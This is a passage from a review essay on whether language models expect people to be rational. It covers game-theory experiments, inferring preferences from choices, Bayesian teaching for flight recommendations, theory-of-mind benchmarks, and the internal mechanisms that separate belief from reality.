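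BehaviorBench measures the size of the errors but not whether models expect too much rationality. A game called the beauty contest is better suited to that question. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the answer for perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else. A player's guess therefore shows how much reasoning they expect from their opponents.

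In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play this game against imagined opponents. For 21 of them, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The difference shows that these models predict that people will be less than fully rational. Kim goes further and interprets it as a sign of self-awareness.

A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, which is realistic for some groups. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with groups of 18 in which guesses averaged 29 among students and 19 among professionals at conferences. In a two-thirds game, the winning numbers would be about 19 and 13. A guess of 20 would therefore be almost perfect against the students but too high against the professionals, whose lower guesses suggest more strategic reasoning.

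Alekseenko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the 2024 models they tested treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, partly because the models tended to choose lower numbers than people did in the same experiments. Low numbers are weak evidence by themselves, because the winning number is always below the average, and even a player who predicted everyone perfectly would guess lower than most people. Losing by going too low is more direct evidence. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that the models often lost this way in the published version of the study, which replicated 16 experiments and included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

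The same models did adjust to descriptions of their opponents. They guessed close to 0 against people at a game theory conference and much higher against first-year undergraduates. But they failed to find the best strategy with only two players, where the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess however rational the opponent is. Overestimating the opponent therefore can't explain this failure.

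By contrast, in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that agents built on language models reasoned less deeply in beauty contests than people had in earlier experiments. Across the games, many models predict that people will be imperfectly rational, but how much error they predict depends on the model and how the opponent is described. These results do not support a general rule that models overestimate how rational people are.

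### When models choose for themselves

Many studies compare people's choices with the choices a model makes itself, which may differ from those it predicts people will make. Models' own choices don't always lean towards rationality. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games, mostly from abstracts. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37%. Under standard game theory, it is never rational to cooperate in that game.

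Models can also make human-like choices for reasons that are not human-like. The St. Petersburg game offers a prize that doubles with each coin toss until the coin lands tails. Its expected value is infinite, but people will pay only a little to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) found that most of 28 models also bid low, but warns that the models may be repeating a learned response. The game is a famous paradox, and the usual human answer appears in many textbooks.

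Repeated rock-paper-scissors is more informative because a player must predict the opponent as well as choose. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models played 300-round games against programs with simple habits, such as choosing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Frontier models won more often than 411 people had against the same programs. The simplest programs that reproduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's play well kept a more detailed record of the opponent than those that reproduced human play. Frontier models can therefore learn an opponent's predictable habit from a long enough history, even when they have no reason to think the habit is rational.

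Earlier models were less flexible. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, against two programs with fixed habits. The models beat one program by a wider margin than people did. Against the other, people finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead, while the models finished 6.4 behind.

Language models and people chose different goals in an open-ended game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) had players pick one of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe. The 175 human players gradually explored the potions, although learning recipes earned them nothing extra, and they differed from one another in how they explored. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur all diverged from this pattern. Most either kept brewing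 a potion they had already solved or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike.

Chain-of-thought helped only a little, and so did telling Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to act as the university students in the original study. The second result is closer to a failed prediction about people, because the prompt asked for human behaviour. It also shows how a wrong forward model could distort an inference about intent. A player who leaves a solved potion for an unsolved one looks mistaken to an observer who assumes the goal is to succeed as often as possible, but the choice makes sense if the player wants to learn.

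Large models can imitate a specific bias if someone describes it precisely. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London trials, piece by piece, and asked for the probability that the defendant was guilty. Without further instructions, large models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with some predictable deviations. The researchers then gave the models equations for biased updating. In one, a juror moves only part of the way from the old belief to the correct new one, so a juror who should go from 50% to 90% might stop at 70%. Large models could follow such rules approximately, but small ones needed extra training.

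Large models can simulate a biased reasoner, so an inability to do so does not explain their over-rational predictions. But in these experiments, the researchers chose the bias and its strength. To predict real people without that help, a model has to infer which error each person is likely to make and how large it will be.

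## Do models allow for error when they infer preferences from choices?

A model that predicts people's choices badly might still infer their preferences well. After testing predictions about gambles, Liu and colleagues tested inference with a task psychologists had designed for people.

### Candies and electric shocks

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) introduces the problem of inferring preferences from choices with an example. Alice orders a boxed lunch that includes an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if hers was the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

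They gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed a choice among one to five options, and the chosen option always included an item called X. About half of the students saw choices between bags of candy and sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and sorted the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The same card can mean different things in the two versions. Someone who takes one candy instead of two others must like it a lot, whereas almost anyone would take one shock instead of two.

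Jern and colleagues compared the students with a Bayesian observer that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice at β = 1, adds up the utilities of the items in each option, and uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from the choice. Its estimates of how much each person liked X put the candy choices in almost the same order as the students did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90. The students agreed with each other less about shocks, and for 21 of the 39, a single surface feature of the choices predicted the ranking better than the observer did.

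Liu and colleagues gave the task to five language models in April and May 2024. GPT-4-Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so the models compared them two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons per ranking. The table shows how closely the models' rankings matched the students' average ranking.

| Model | Candies, chain-of-thought | Candies, zero-shot | Shocks, chain-of-thought | Shocks, zero-shot |
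|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The models may have seen the original results in training. Liu and colleagues think this did not help the models, because the pairwise format was new and they shuffled the colours and the order of the options.

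Written reasoning made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4o's candy rankings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the Bayesian observer's, but 0.77 with a cruder measure of how improbable the choice was, regardless of the person's tastes. This measure fails when every bag contains X. If there are four bags, someone choosing at random has only a one-in-four chance of picking a particular one, but their choice reveals nothing about whether they like X. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o may have partly mistaken improbable choices for evidence of a preference.

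When GPT-4o used reasoning, its rankings of the shocks were closer to the students' (0.87) than to any rational model's (0.74 at best). Liu and colleagues suggest that language models and people may share some shortcuts.

The study's broader conclusion, based on both of its halves, is that language models have learned what people expect of each other rather than how people behave. People often choose irrationally themselves but interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational, and models seem to interpret choices the same way. This expectation of rationality could also explain why a model that acts rationally can strike its users as human-like.

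### Why the rankings cannot reveal an allowance for error

The conclusion depends on evidence of how much error the models expect, and a ranking provides almost none. Jern and colleagues give a small example in which each candy has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. The table gives the estimated utility of candy X after four different choices. The β = 1 column shows their results, and the other two columns repeat the calculation for an observer who expects more mistakes and for one who expects none and assumes that people break ties at random.

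| Choice | Observer with β = 0.5 | Observer with β = 1 | Observer who expects no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and X, instead of B and X | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A and X, instead of B | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| X, instead of A | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.64 |
| X, instead of A or B | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.78 |

The observers disagree about how much each choice reveals, but they rank the choices in the same order. Jern and colleagues report a similar result for the full set of cards, where an observer who assumes perfect choice makes nearly the same predictions as their own observer. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 with people is therefore compatible with GPT-4o expecting either flawless or fairly careless choices.

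Even the observer model that Liu and colleagues use as their standard of rationality allows for mistakes. At β = 1, and with the range of utilities that Jern and colleagues assumed for candies, it predicts that a person choosing between two single candies will take the one they like less about one time in six. So agreement with this observer model is not evidence that a language model assumes people are perfectly rational.

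The cards also include no choice that an observer would have to call a mistake, because for every choice, some set of utilities makes the chosen option the best one. For example, a person who takes X instead of a bag of four other candies could like X more than the other four together. Jern and colleagues deliberately left out choices in which one bag holds everything in another bag and more. Such choices would help test whether models allow for error. If every candy has some value to the person, taking X alone when X and A together were on offer is a mistake, and an observer who assumes perfect choice can't explain it.

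The task does test one kind of discounting. Five of the cards offered only one bag, so the person had no choice and a good observer should learn nothing from them. But the prompt stated this, so the language models did not have to work it out. On another eight cards, every bag contained X, and the prompt contained no hint about those.

Jern and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether people expect others to make mistakes when choosing. They showed 30 people eight pairs of choices. The two choices in each pair are equally informative to an observer who assumes people always choose what they like best, but not to one who expects occasional mistakes. In one pair, one person makes a choice once and another makes the same choice repeatedly. The repetition is informative only if people sometimes make mistakes, because it makes the choice less likely to be one. In all eight pairs, participants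 drew the stronger conclusion from the choice that is more informative to an observer who expects mistakes.

People therefore do allow for some error when they interpret choices. Liu and colleagues summarise the same paper as showing that people attribute "almost perfectly rational decision-making models" to others, but the eight pairs contradict that summary. Liu and colleagues did not give these pairs to the language models. Doing so would be easy and would show whether a model allows for random slips, though not whether it allows for a bias in a known direction.

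### Learning a traveller's preferences over five rounds

Estimating preferences from several choices is harder, because the observer has to combine them. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated traveller and an assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the traveller chose. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

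Each traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. Excluding the traveller who is indifferent to all four leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 travellers. They always choose the flight with the highest weighted sum, without error.

There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can do the inference exactly. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, eliminates every set that would have led to a different choice, and recommends flights according to the average of those that remain. Its accuracy is the upper limit for the task, and the best assistants approached 80% accuracy after five rounds.

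Language models did much worse. Three mid-sized open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 37%, where random guessing would give 33%. Larger models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, also scored well below the Bayesian Assistant, and most models hardly improved after the first round. When 720 people played the assistant, they did better than the mid-sized models and slightly worse than the larger ones, but they clearly improved between the first round and the fifth.

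Qiu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought, replacing the flight descriptions with plain numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds, but none of these helped Gemma. The pretrained version of Gemma did about as well as the post-trained one, so there is no sign that post-training had suppressed an ability.

But poor recommendations do not prove poor inference. When the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences into the prompt, Gemma's recommendations did not improve. They also asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. These calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations, so the models had inferred more about the traveller than they used.

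Training largely fixed the problem. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant in 6,240 conversations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds, when the Assistant had little information. This method, which they call Bayesian teaching, raised average accuracy to about 75%, compared with 61% for models trained to imitate an "oracle" that always knew the right flight. Models trained with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

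The Bayesian Assistant's guesses are sometimes wrong, but they are reasonable given the evidence so far, so they show a network how much to conclude from each choice. This may be why they taught Gemma more than right answers did. Another possible explanation is that occasional errors keep a network from memorising its training data. To test this, the researchers trained Gemma on an oracle that gave a random wrong answer 40% of the time, and Gemma did barely better than with no training. After training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, Gemma also responded more to informative choices. If the flights differ only in price, for example, the traveller's choice reveals a lot about how much they care about price. The original Gemma did no better when it had seen more informative choices.

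The skill carried over to tasks outside the training. Accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% for recommendations of real products in a simulated web shop. A Bayesian program for the shop would be hard to write, because shoppers may care about any feature of a product, such as a shirt's fabric or whether it is machine washable.

Bayesian teaching is a good example of amortized inference, but it is evidence against these networks having an implicit model of people. They had not learned from text how to combine information from several choices, and learned to do so only when researchers supplied a hand-written model of how travellers choose. That model also assumes travellers make no errors.

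The networks are old. A current model would probably do much better on this task, given how well reasoning models did in Filbry and colleagues' tests. But it would need to assume something about how travellers choose, and the easiest assumption to calculate with is that they choose perfectly.

### What happens when the user makes mistakes

The Bayesian Assistant relies on travellers never choosing the wrong flight. A single choice that contradicts a set of preferences eliminates that set permanently, even if it is the true one. If a traveller picks a wrong flight one time in ten, the true preferences have a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of remaining after five rounds. At four times in ten, the chance is 8%. An assistant that allowed for one error in ten, split evenly between the two wrong flights, would instead divide the odds of the contradicted preferences by 18 relative to those that fit the choice,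 so later choices could restore them.

Qiu and colleagues tested assistants with travellers who sometimes chose a flight other than their best one. Every assistant did worse as travellers made more mistakes. But when travellers made mistakes between 10% and 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, even though its training included no such mistakes.

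Qiu and colleagues present this as an advantage of language models over hand-written programs, but it may just be a side effect of imperfect imitation. A network that only approximates its teacher will rarely rule out a possibility completely, so it behaves as if it allowed for a few mistakes. The comparison also favors Gemma, because the program it was compared with made no allowance for mistakes. A Bayesian program with even a rough allowance for them would be a fairer comparison. The simulated mistakes were also random, so the experiment did not test how models handle systematic bias.

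The researchers asked 500 real users to state their preferences for each feature of a flight and then choose among three flights in five rounds. Although the users were told to stick to their stated preferences, their choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time.

Not all of the rest were mistakes. The researchers worked out what each person should have chosen using the same weighted sum that defines the simulated travellers. Someone who likes low fares but refuses to spend more than ten hours on a plane will often depart from that formula without making a mistake. Treating the questionnaire answers as people's true preferences, and bookings that conflict with them as mistakes, is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour.

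With these users, the original language models did well from the first round but did not improve. Most people prefer cheaper flights, so a model can make good recommendations by assuming that everyone does. The original Gemma scored around 60% on simulated travellers with the preferences that people had stated, compared with 37% when all preferences were equally common.

One analysis comes close to measuring whether a model can infer people's preferences despite their errors. It used real users' choices, inconsistencies included, but scored the assistants' predictions against what the users' stated preferences implied for 100 new sets of flights. The original Gemma started ahead but became less accurate with each round of choices it saw, and the trained Gemma was the most accurate by the end. This does not show that either version could recognise a mistake, because nobody knew which choices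 were mistakes or what had caused them. The original Gemma also handled feedback badly even when travellers made no errors.

### Preferences that the choices may not show

Yechiam and Tarabeih's invented currencies let us compare choices that reveal a preference with choices that may not. In their first study, they told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, although one Tenit was worth the same as one Tana. Those people gave up money to get Tenits, so they must have liked Tenits. In the second study, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and they might just have wanted the larger sum.

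The models then chose for themselves between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. In both studies they tended to favour the currency that people had picked. The standardised effect was about the same in each study. The paper gives 0.72 for the second, and both 0.61 and 0.82 for the first. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy what people do without working out what the behaviour implies.

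The second study is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Its largest pair of sums was 413 Tenits and 407 Tanas, and people took the Tenits. So they can't have valued a Tana at more than 1.5% above a Tenit, but they could have preferred Tenits by any amount. Suppose an observer reads the prompt's remark that people treat the currencies differently, and initially thinks they might value either one at up to 20% more than the other, with every value in between equally likely. After seeing the choices, the observer should put the probability that people prefer Tenits at 20/21.5, or 93%. GPT-4o's conclusion that people liked Tenits better was therefore reasonable, given the information in the prompt.

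The same observer would still expect a stronger preference in the first study, with Tenits worth about 15% more on average, against 9% in the second. The models' similar behaviour in the two studies suggests that they missed this difference, but the sure-thing choices measured it only coarsely. A better test would drop the sentence about treating the currencies differently. The simplest explanation of the second set of choices would then be that people like money, and a model that still inferred a preference for Tenits would clearly be wrong.

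Copying was less common when the sure amount was below the average value of the lottery. In the first study, 37.5% of the model runs took a sure 10 when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other one. The share fell to 17% when the sure amount was only 5, half the lottery's average value.

In the third study, the models read about an experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin flips that could win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version the participants were loss-averse, and in the other they took most of the bets. The models' own choices followed the version they had read. Qwen gave losses 1.74 times the weight of gains after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.94 times after reading the other version. For GPT-4o the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07.

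Having 43 participants instead of 10,583 made almost no difference, which Yechiam and Tarabeih see as a sign of shallow copying. But 43 people are enough to conclude that the two groups differed. About 40% of the loss-averse group accepted the bet with a $5 loss, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, compared with 80% of the other group.

In the fourth study, GPT-4o copied the loss aversion reported in a review's abstract. It weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract, and 1.52 times after reading the full paper. Qwen hardly reacted, with weights ranging only from 1.05 to 1.17 across the abstracts. In a follow-up, GPT-4o considered all the bets together instead of one at a time. The behaviour it had read about then affected its choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not reduce its average winnings.

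Neither of these studies measured how the models interpret the people they read about. If someone turns down a bet to win $6 or lose $5, a model could infer that the person wants more money but overreacts to losses (loss aversion), or that the person does not care about money. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test which of these the models infer.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given language models choices distorted by a known bias, varied that bias, and measured which goal the models infer. Such a study could be based on the simulated diners that Evans and colleagues created in 2015. The closest recent work, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gives biased comparisons less weight in training but does not test whether a language model can infer what the rater wanted.

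The preselected-flight test would fill part of this gap for defaults, but limited attention needs a different test. Suppose a page lists three flights. The first costs $200 and takes five hours, the second costs $300 and takes seven, and the third costs $400 and takes three. A traveller who is equally likely to want the cheapest flight or the shortest books the first. If they read the whole list, they wanted the cheapest, because someone who wanted the shortest would have booked the third. If they stopped after two flights, the booking is no evidence of which they wanted, because the first flight is both cheaper and shorter than the second. The probability that they wanted the cheapest should then be 0.5 instead of 1.

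The prompt's wording determines what the test measures. If the prompt states that the traveller read only two flights, the test measures whether a model can reason backwards from a stated error. To test for an implicit model of error, the prompt could say only that the third flight was at the bottom of a long page and that the traveller booked within seconds while running for a train. The model would then have to use its own knowledge of people to infer that the traveller probably overlooked the third flight.

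The same lapse could be added to Qiu and colleagues' five-round task, where exact answers are available for comparison. A traveller who reads only the first two of three randomly ordered flights misses the best one a third of the time. The Bayesian Assistant, which assumes travellers consider every flight, would eliminate this traveller's true preferences within five rounds 87% of the time. An assistant that accounted for this habit would keep them, because it would compare each booking only with the other flight the traveller had read.

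## What theory-of-mind tests show about modelling mistakes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The standard test is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children in the 1980s and researchers now give to language models.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses a story in which Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and makes a note to buy lunch there later. After she drives out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model is asked where Alice would go to find the truck, and the right answer is Elm Avenue. A model that answers "Juniper Lane" has given the truck's real location instead of the one Alice has in mind. In a control version, Alice watches the truck move, so the right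 answer is Juniper Lane.

### Acting on a false belief is rational

Alice wants tacos and drives to Elm Avenue, which is the wrong street, because her information is out of date. Her reasoning is sound, since Elm Avenue is the best choice given what she knows. To predict this, an observer has to track what Alice has seen and assume that she acts sensibly on it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) summarises this view of behaviour: "an agent goes somewhere because they want something and believe it is available". The view accounts for ignorance but not for bias, habit or poor planning. A model could therefore score perfectly on false-belief tasks while expecting everyone to be perfectly rational.

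Allowing for ignorance still helps to infer someone's intent, as with the walker who did not know that the burger joint had closed. But in the standard task, the story gives the goal and the language model must predict the belief or action, so the task tests a forward model rather than an inverse one that infers the goal from behaviour.

A test of whether a language model accounts for human mistakes would give the character all the relevant facts. Suppose Alice knows that the taco truck is on Juniper Lane and closes at one o'clock, and she arrives at five past. The language model has to infer whether she came for tacos or for the post office next door. The story could have an easy and a hard version, with Alice equally late and equally well informed in both. In the easy version, she left at 12:50 for a 15-minute drive, so she could hardly have expected to make it. In the hard version, she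 left at 11:40 with four errands to do on the way, and she knew how long each would take. The errands and the drive add up to 85 minutes, which is easy to get wrong in one's head.

Suppose half the people who drive there want tacos, and half of those who want the post office arrive after one o'clock. The table gives the probability that Alice came for tacos, using invented error rates.

| What the observer expects of people who want tacos | Easy version | Hard version |
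|---|---|---|
| They never miscalculate | 0 | 0 |
| They arrive too late 20% of the time, whatever the plan | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| They arrive too late 5% of the time with the easy plan and 40% with the hard one | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Only the third observer's answer depends on how hard the plan was, so if a language model's two answers differed, that would be evidence that it models limited planning.

Alice does hold a false belief in the hard version, since she expects to arrive on time. But that belief comes from her own arithmetic, so an observer who tracks only what people have seen and heard could not predict it. Temptation is a clearer case of a mistake without a false belief, since a smoker who wants to quit may keep smoking despite knowing the facts about cigarettes.

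Hand-written programs such as Evans and colleagues' allow for errors of this kind, and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) cites a 2021 example by Alanqary and colleagues. But these programs don't test what a language model has learned. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer because it examines whether bad moves in a grid world come from wrong beliefs, wrong preferences or a failure to act on either, but the moves are a language model's own. The theory-of-mind benchmarks discussed below don't require models to diagnose someone else's mistakes in this way.

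### Opponents who think only so far ahead

In the nearest existing test, from *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason to a fixed depth. A level-0 program does not reason about the other player. A level-1 program predicts the other player's move and counters it, and a level-2 program expects the other player to predict and counter its own move. The best strategy is to reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent, so a player has to work out how deeply the opponent reasons.

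Over 40 rounds per opponent, people's scores fell slightly as the programs became more sophisticated, while a DeepSeek chat model's scores fell steeply. GPT-5's scores rose, and it scored higher than people at every level. The researchers then used each player's moves to estimate how deeply the player thought the opponent was reasoning. GPT-5's most common estimated depth was the correct one against all three programs. For people, this was clearly true only against the simplest program.

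GPT-5 can therefore infer one trait of an opponent, a limited depth of reasoning, from behaviour alone. This is better evidence than any false-belief score that GPT-5 models limited planning. However, the opponents were programs with no human bias, and their goal was fixed and known. GPT-5 also had the last ten rounds in its prompt, while people had to remember them. Players who reasoned at the right depth more often did not reliably score higher, so the estimated depths may not fully explain why GPT-5 won.

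### The dispute over false-belief scores

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether models pass even the standard task, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new stories, which they could not have memorised, written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman altered such stories so that nobody would be fooled, for example by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the character.

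In 2024, Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and outperformed them at understanding irony. Sahin and colleagues note that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the false-belief stories, so a model's failure on them does not by itself show that it lacks an ability people have. Sclar and colleagues later used a program to search for stories that models find difficult. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy was 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0%. Because the search selected for failure, these figures show how fragile the ability was but do not measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

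In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 passages to see how much of this ability a network can get from text alone. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is there. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

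Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. The average was 56.4%, against 50% for guessing. Larger models did better, but post-training made no significant difference, and a version of OLMo 2 13B with only pretraining was among the best. Pretraining alone can therefore teach a model something about what a character does not know. The sample left out the strongest commercial models, so the results do not show how well current assistants do.

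The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Both people and models were more likely to name the original place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints that the belief is false. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model, so patterns in language could explain it. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, which suggests that people use something these models did not learn from text.

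### Knowing a belief without using it

Inferring intent requires identifying what someone believes and using that belief to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models, where guessing would give 50%.

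| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Nearly all of the models' errors come after the first question. GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character did not know, but it predicted the wrong act more than a third of the time. If such a model inferred goals by working backwards from its own predictions, it would expect Mary to report the mould. When she paid instead, it would conclude that she doesn't mind mouldy chips.

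The third question is the most relevant to mistakes because it asks whether an act was reasonable. Paying was sensible given what Mary knew, yet GPT-4o called such acts unreasonable about 85% of the time, wrongly treating ignorance as bad judgment. This may be partly due to the wording, since "reasonable" could mean "wise in light of all the facts".

Reminding the models of their own answer about the character's awareness helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on what the character would do and 84.1% on whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step was less effective, because its reasoning could leave out the character's point of view. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control,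 although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether models lack the ability or fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting actions to 63.2%, and small updates to its weights on a solved example raised it further to 69.7%. Much of the gap was therefore a failure to use an ability the model already had. But showing the model a solved example in its prompt improved its predictions of actions while lowering its accuracy in judging whether they were reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%, which suggests that predicting actions and judging them are partly separate skills.

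The gap also appears outside short stories. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on inferring speakers' mental states from a dialogue and on forecasting what followed. All 14 were worse at forecasting in all three domains. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap overall, and DeepSeek V3 had the largest.

Models may also fail to anticipate people unless prompted to. Sohail and colleagues had models play a worker who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an adaptive employer program chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice first, it chose to work in nearly half the rounds, and its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about what people earned. Without this instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

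### Where models keep belief and reality apart

A model can answer a theory-of-mind question correctly by tracking what characters believe or by recognising a familiar kind of story. To tell these apart, researchers have looked at models' internal computation. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues showed that simple probes could read a character's belief from a model's activations, separately from what was true, and that steering these activations changed the model's answers.

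Steele, Wen and Han took this further in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two kinds of small components of the activations that change the answer in a specific way when copied from one text into another.

The first "slot" holds a value, such as the colour blue. Copying it from another text changed the model's answer to that text's colour almost as strongly for questions about reality as for questions about belief. The slot therefore stores what someone believes or what is true, but does not control which of the two the model reports.

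The second kind of component, which the researchers call a router, makes that selection. Without intervention, the prompt "The cup is" usually produces the real colour, red. The researchers took the belief router from a sentence about someone else's belief about a different object and colour, and inserted it at the end of the prompt. In every case, the answer switched to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, rather than the colour in the other sentence. When they removed the router from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%. A separate router controlled the answers about reality.

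The models could also infer beliefs that the text did not state. If Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting, Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw flipped Qwen2.5-7B's answer 99% of the time. Many of these results come from models without post-training, so pretraining is enough to produce the mechanism. But every answer was a colour or a material, and Steele and colleagues say they did not test whether models predict actions from beliefs.

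*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces a related mechanism through training. An AI research system built on Claude Opus 4.7 designed and ran the experiments. A typical prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks either what James believes or where the final really is. The system examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another.

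In Pythia-1B, a small model, disabling a single attention head cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the real location stayed at 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the real location from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. Neither change made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The developers published versions of the model from throughout its training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, it was already good at reporting James's belief, but its ability to stick to the facts despite his belief developed later and more gradually.

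The system also amplified the heads relevant to each question, which raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest of three Pythia models and by 3.5 in the largest. These heads clearly affect the answers, but the prompts state what James believes, so a model can answer by copying the name of the city. The early appearance of the ability is consistent with copying. Carol's belief about the cup is a better test because the model has to infer it from what she saw.

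### Out-of-date beliefs, photographs and variables

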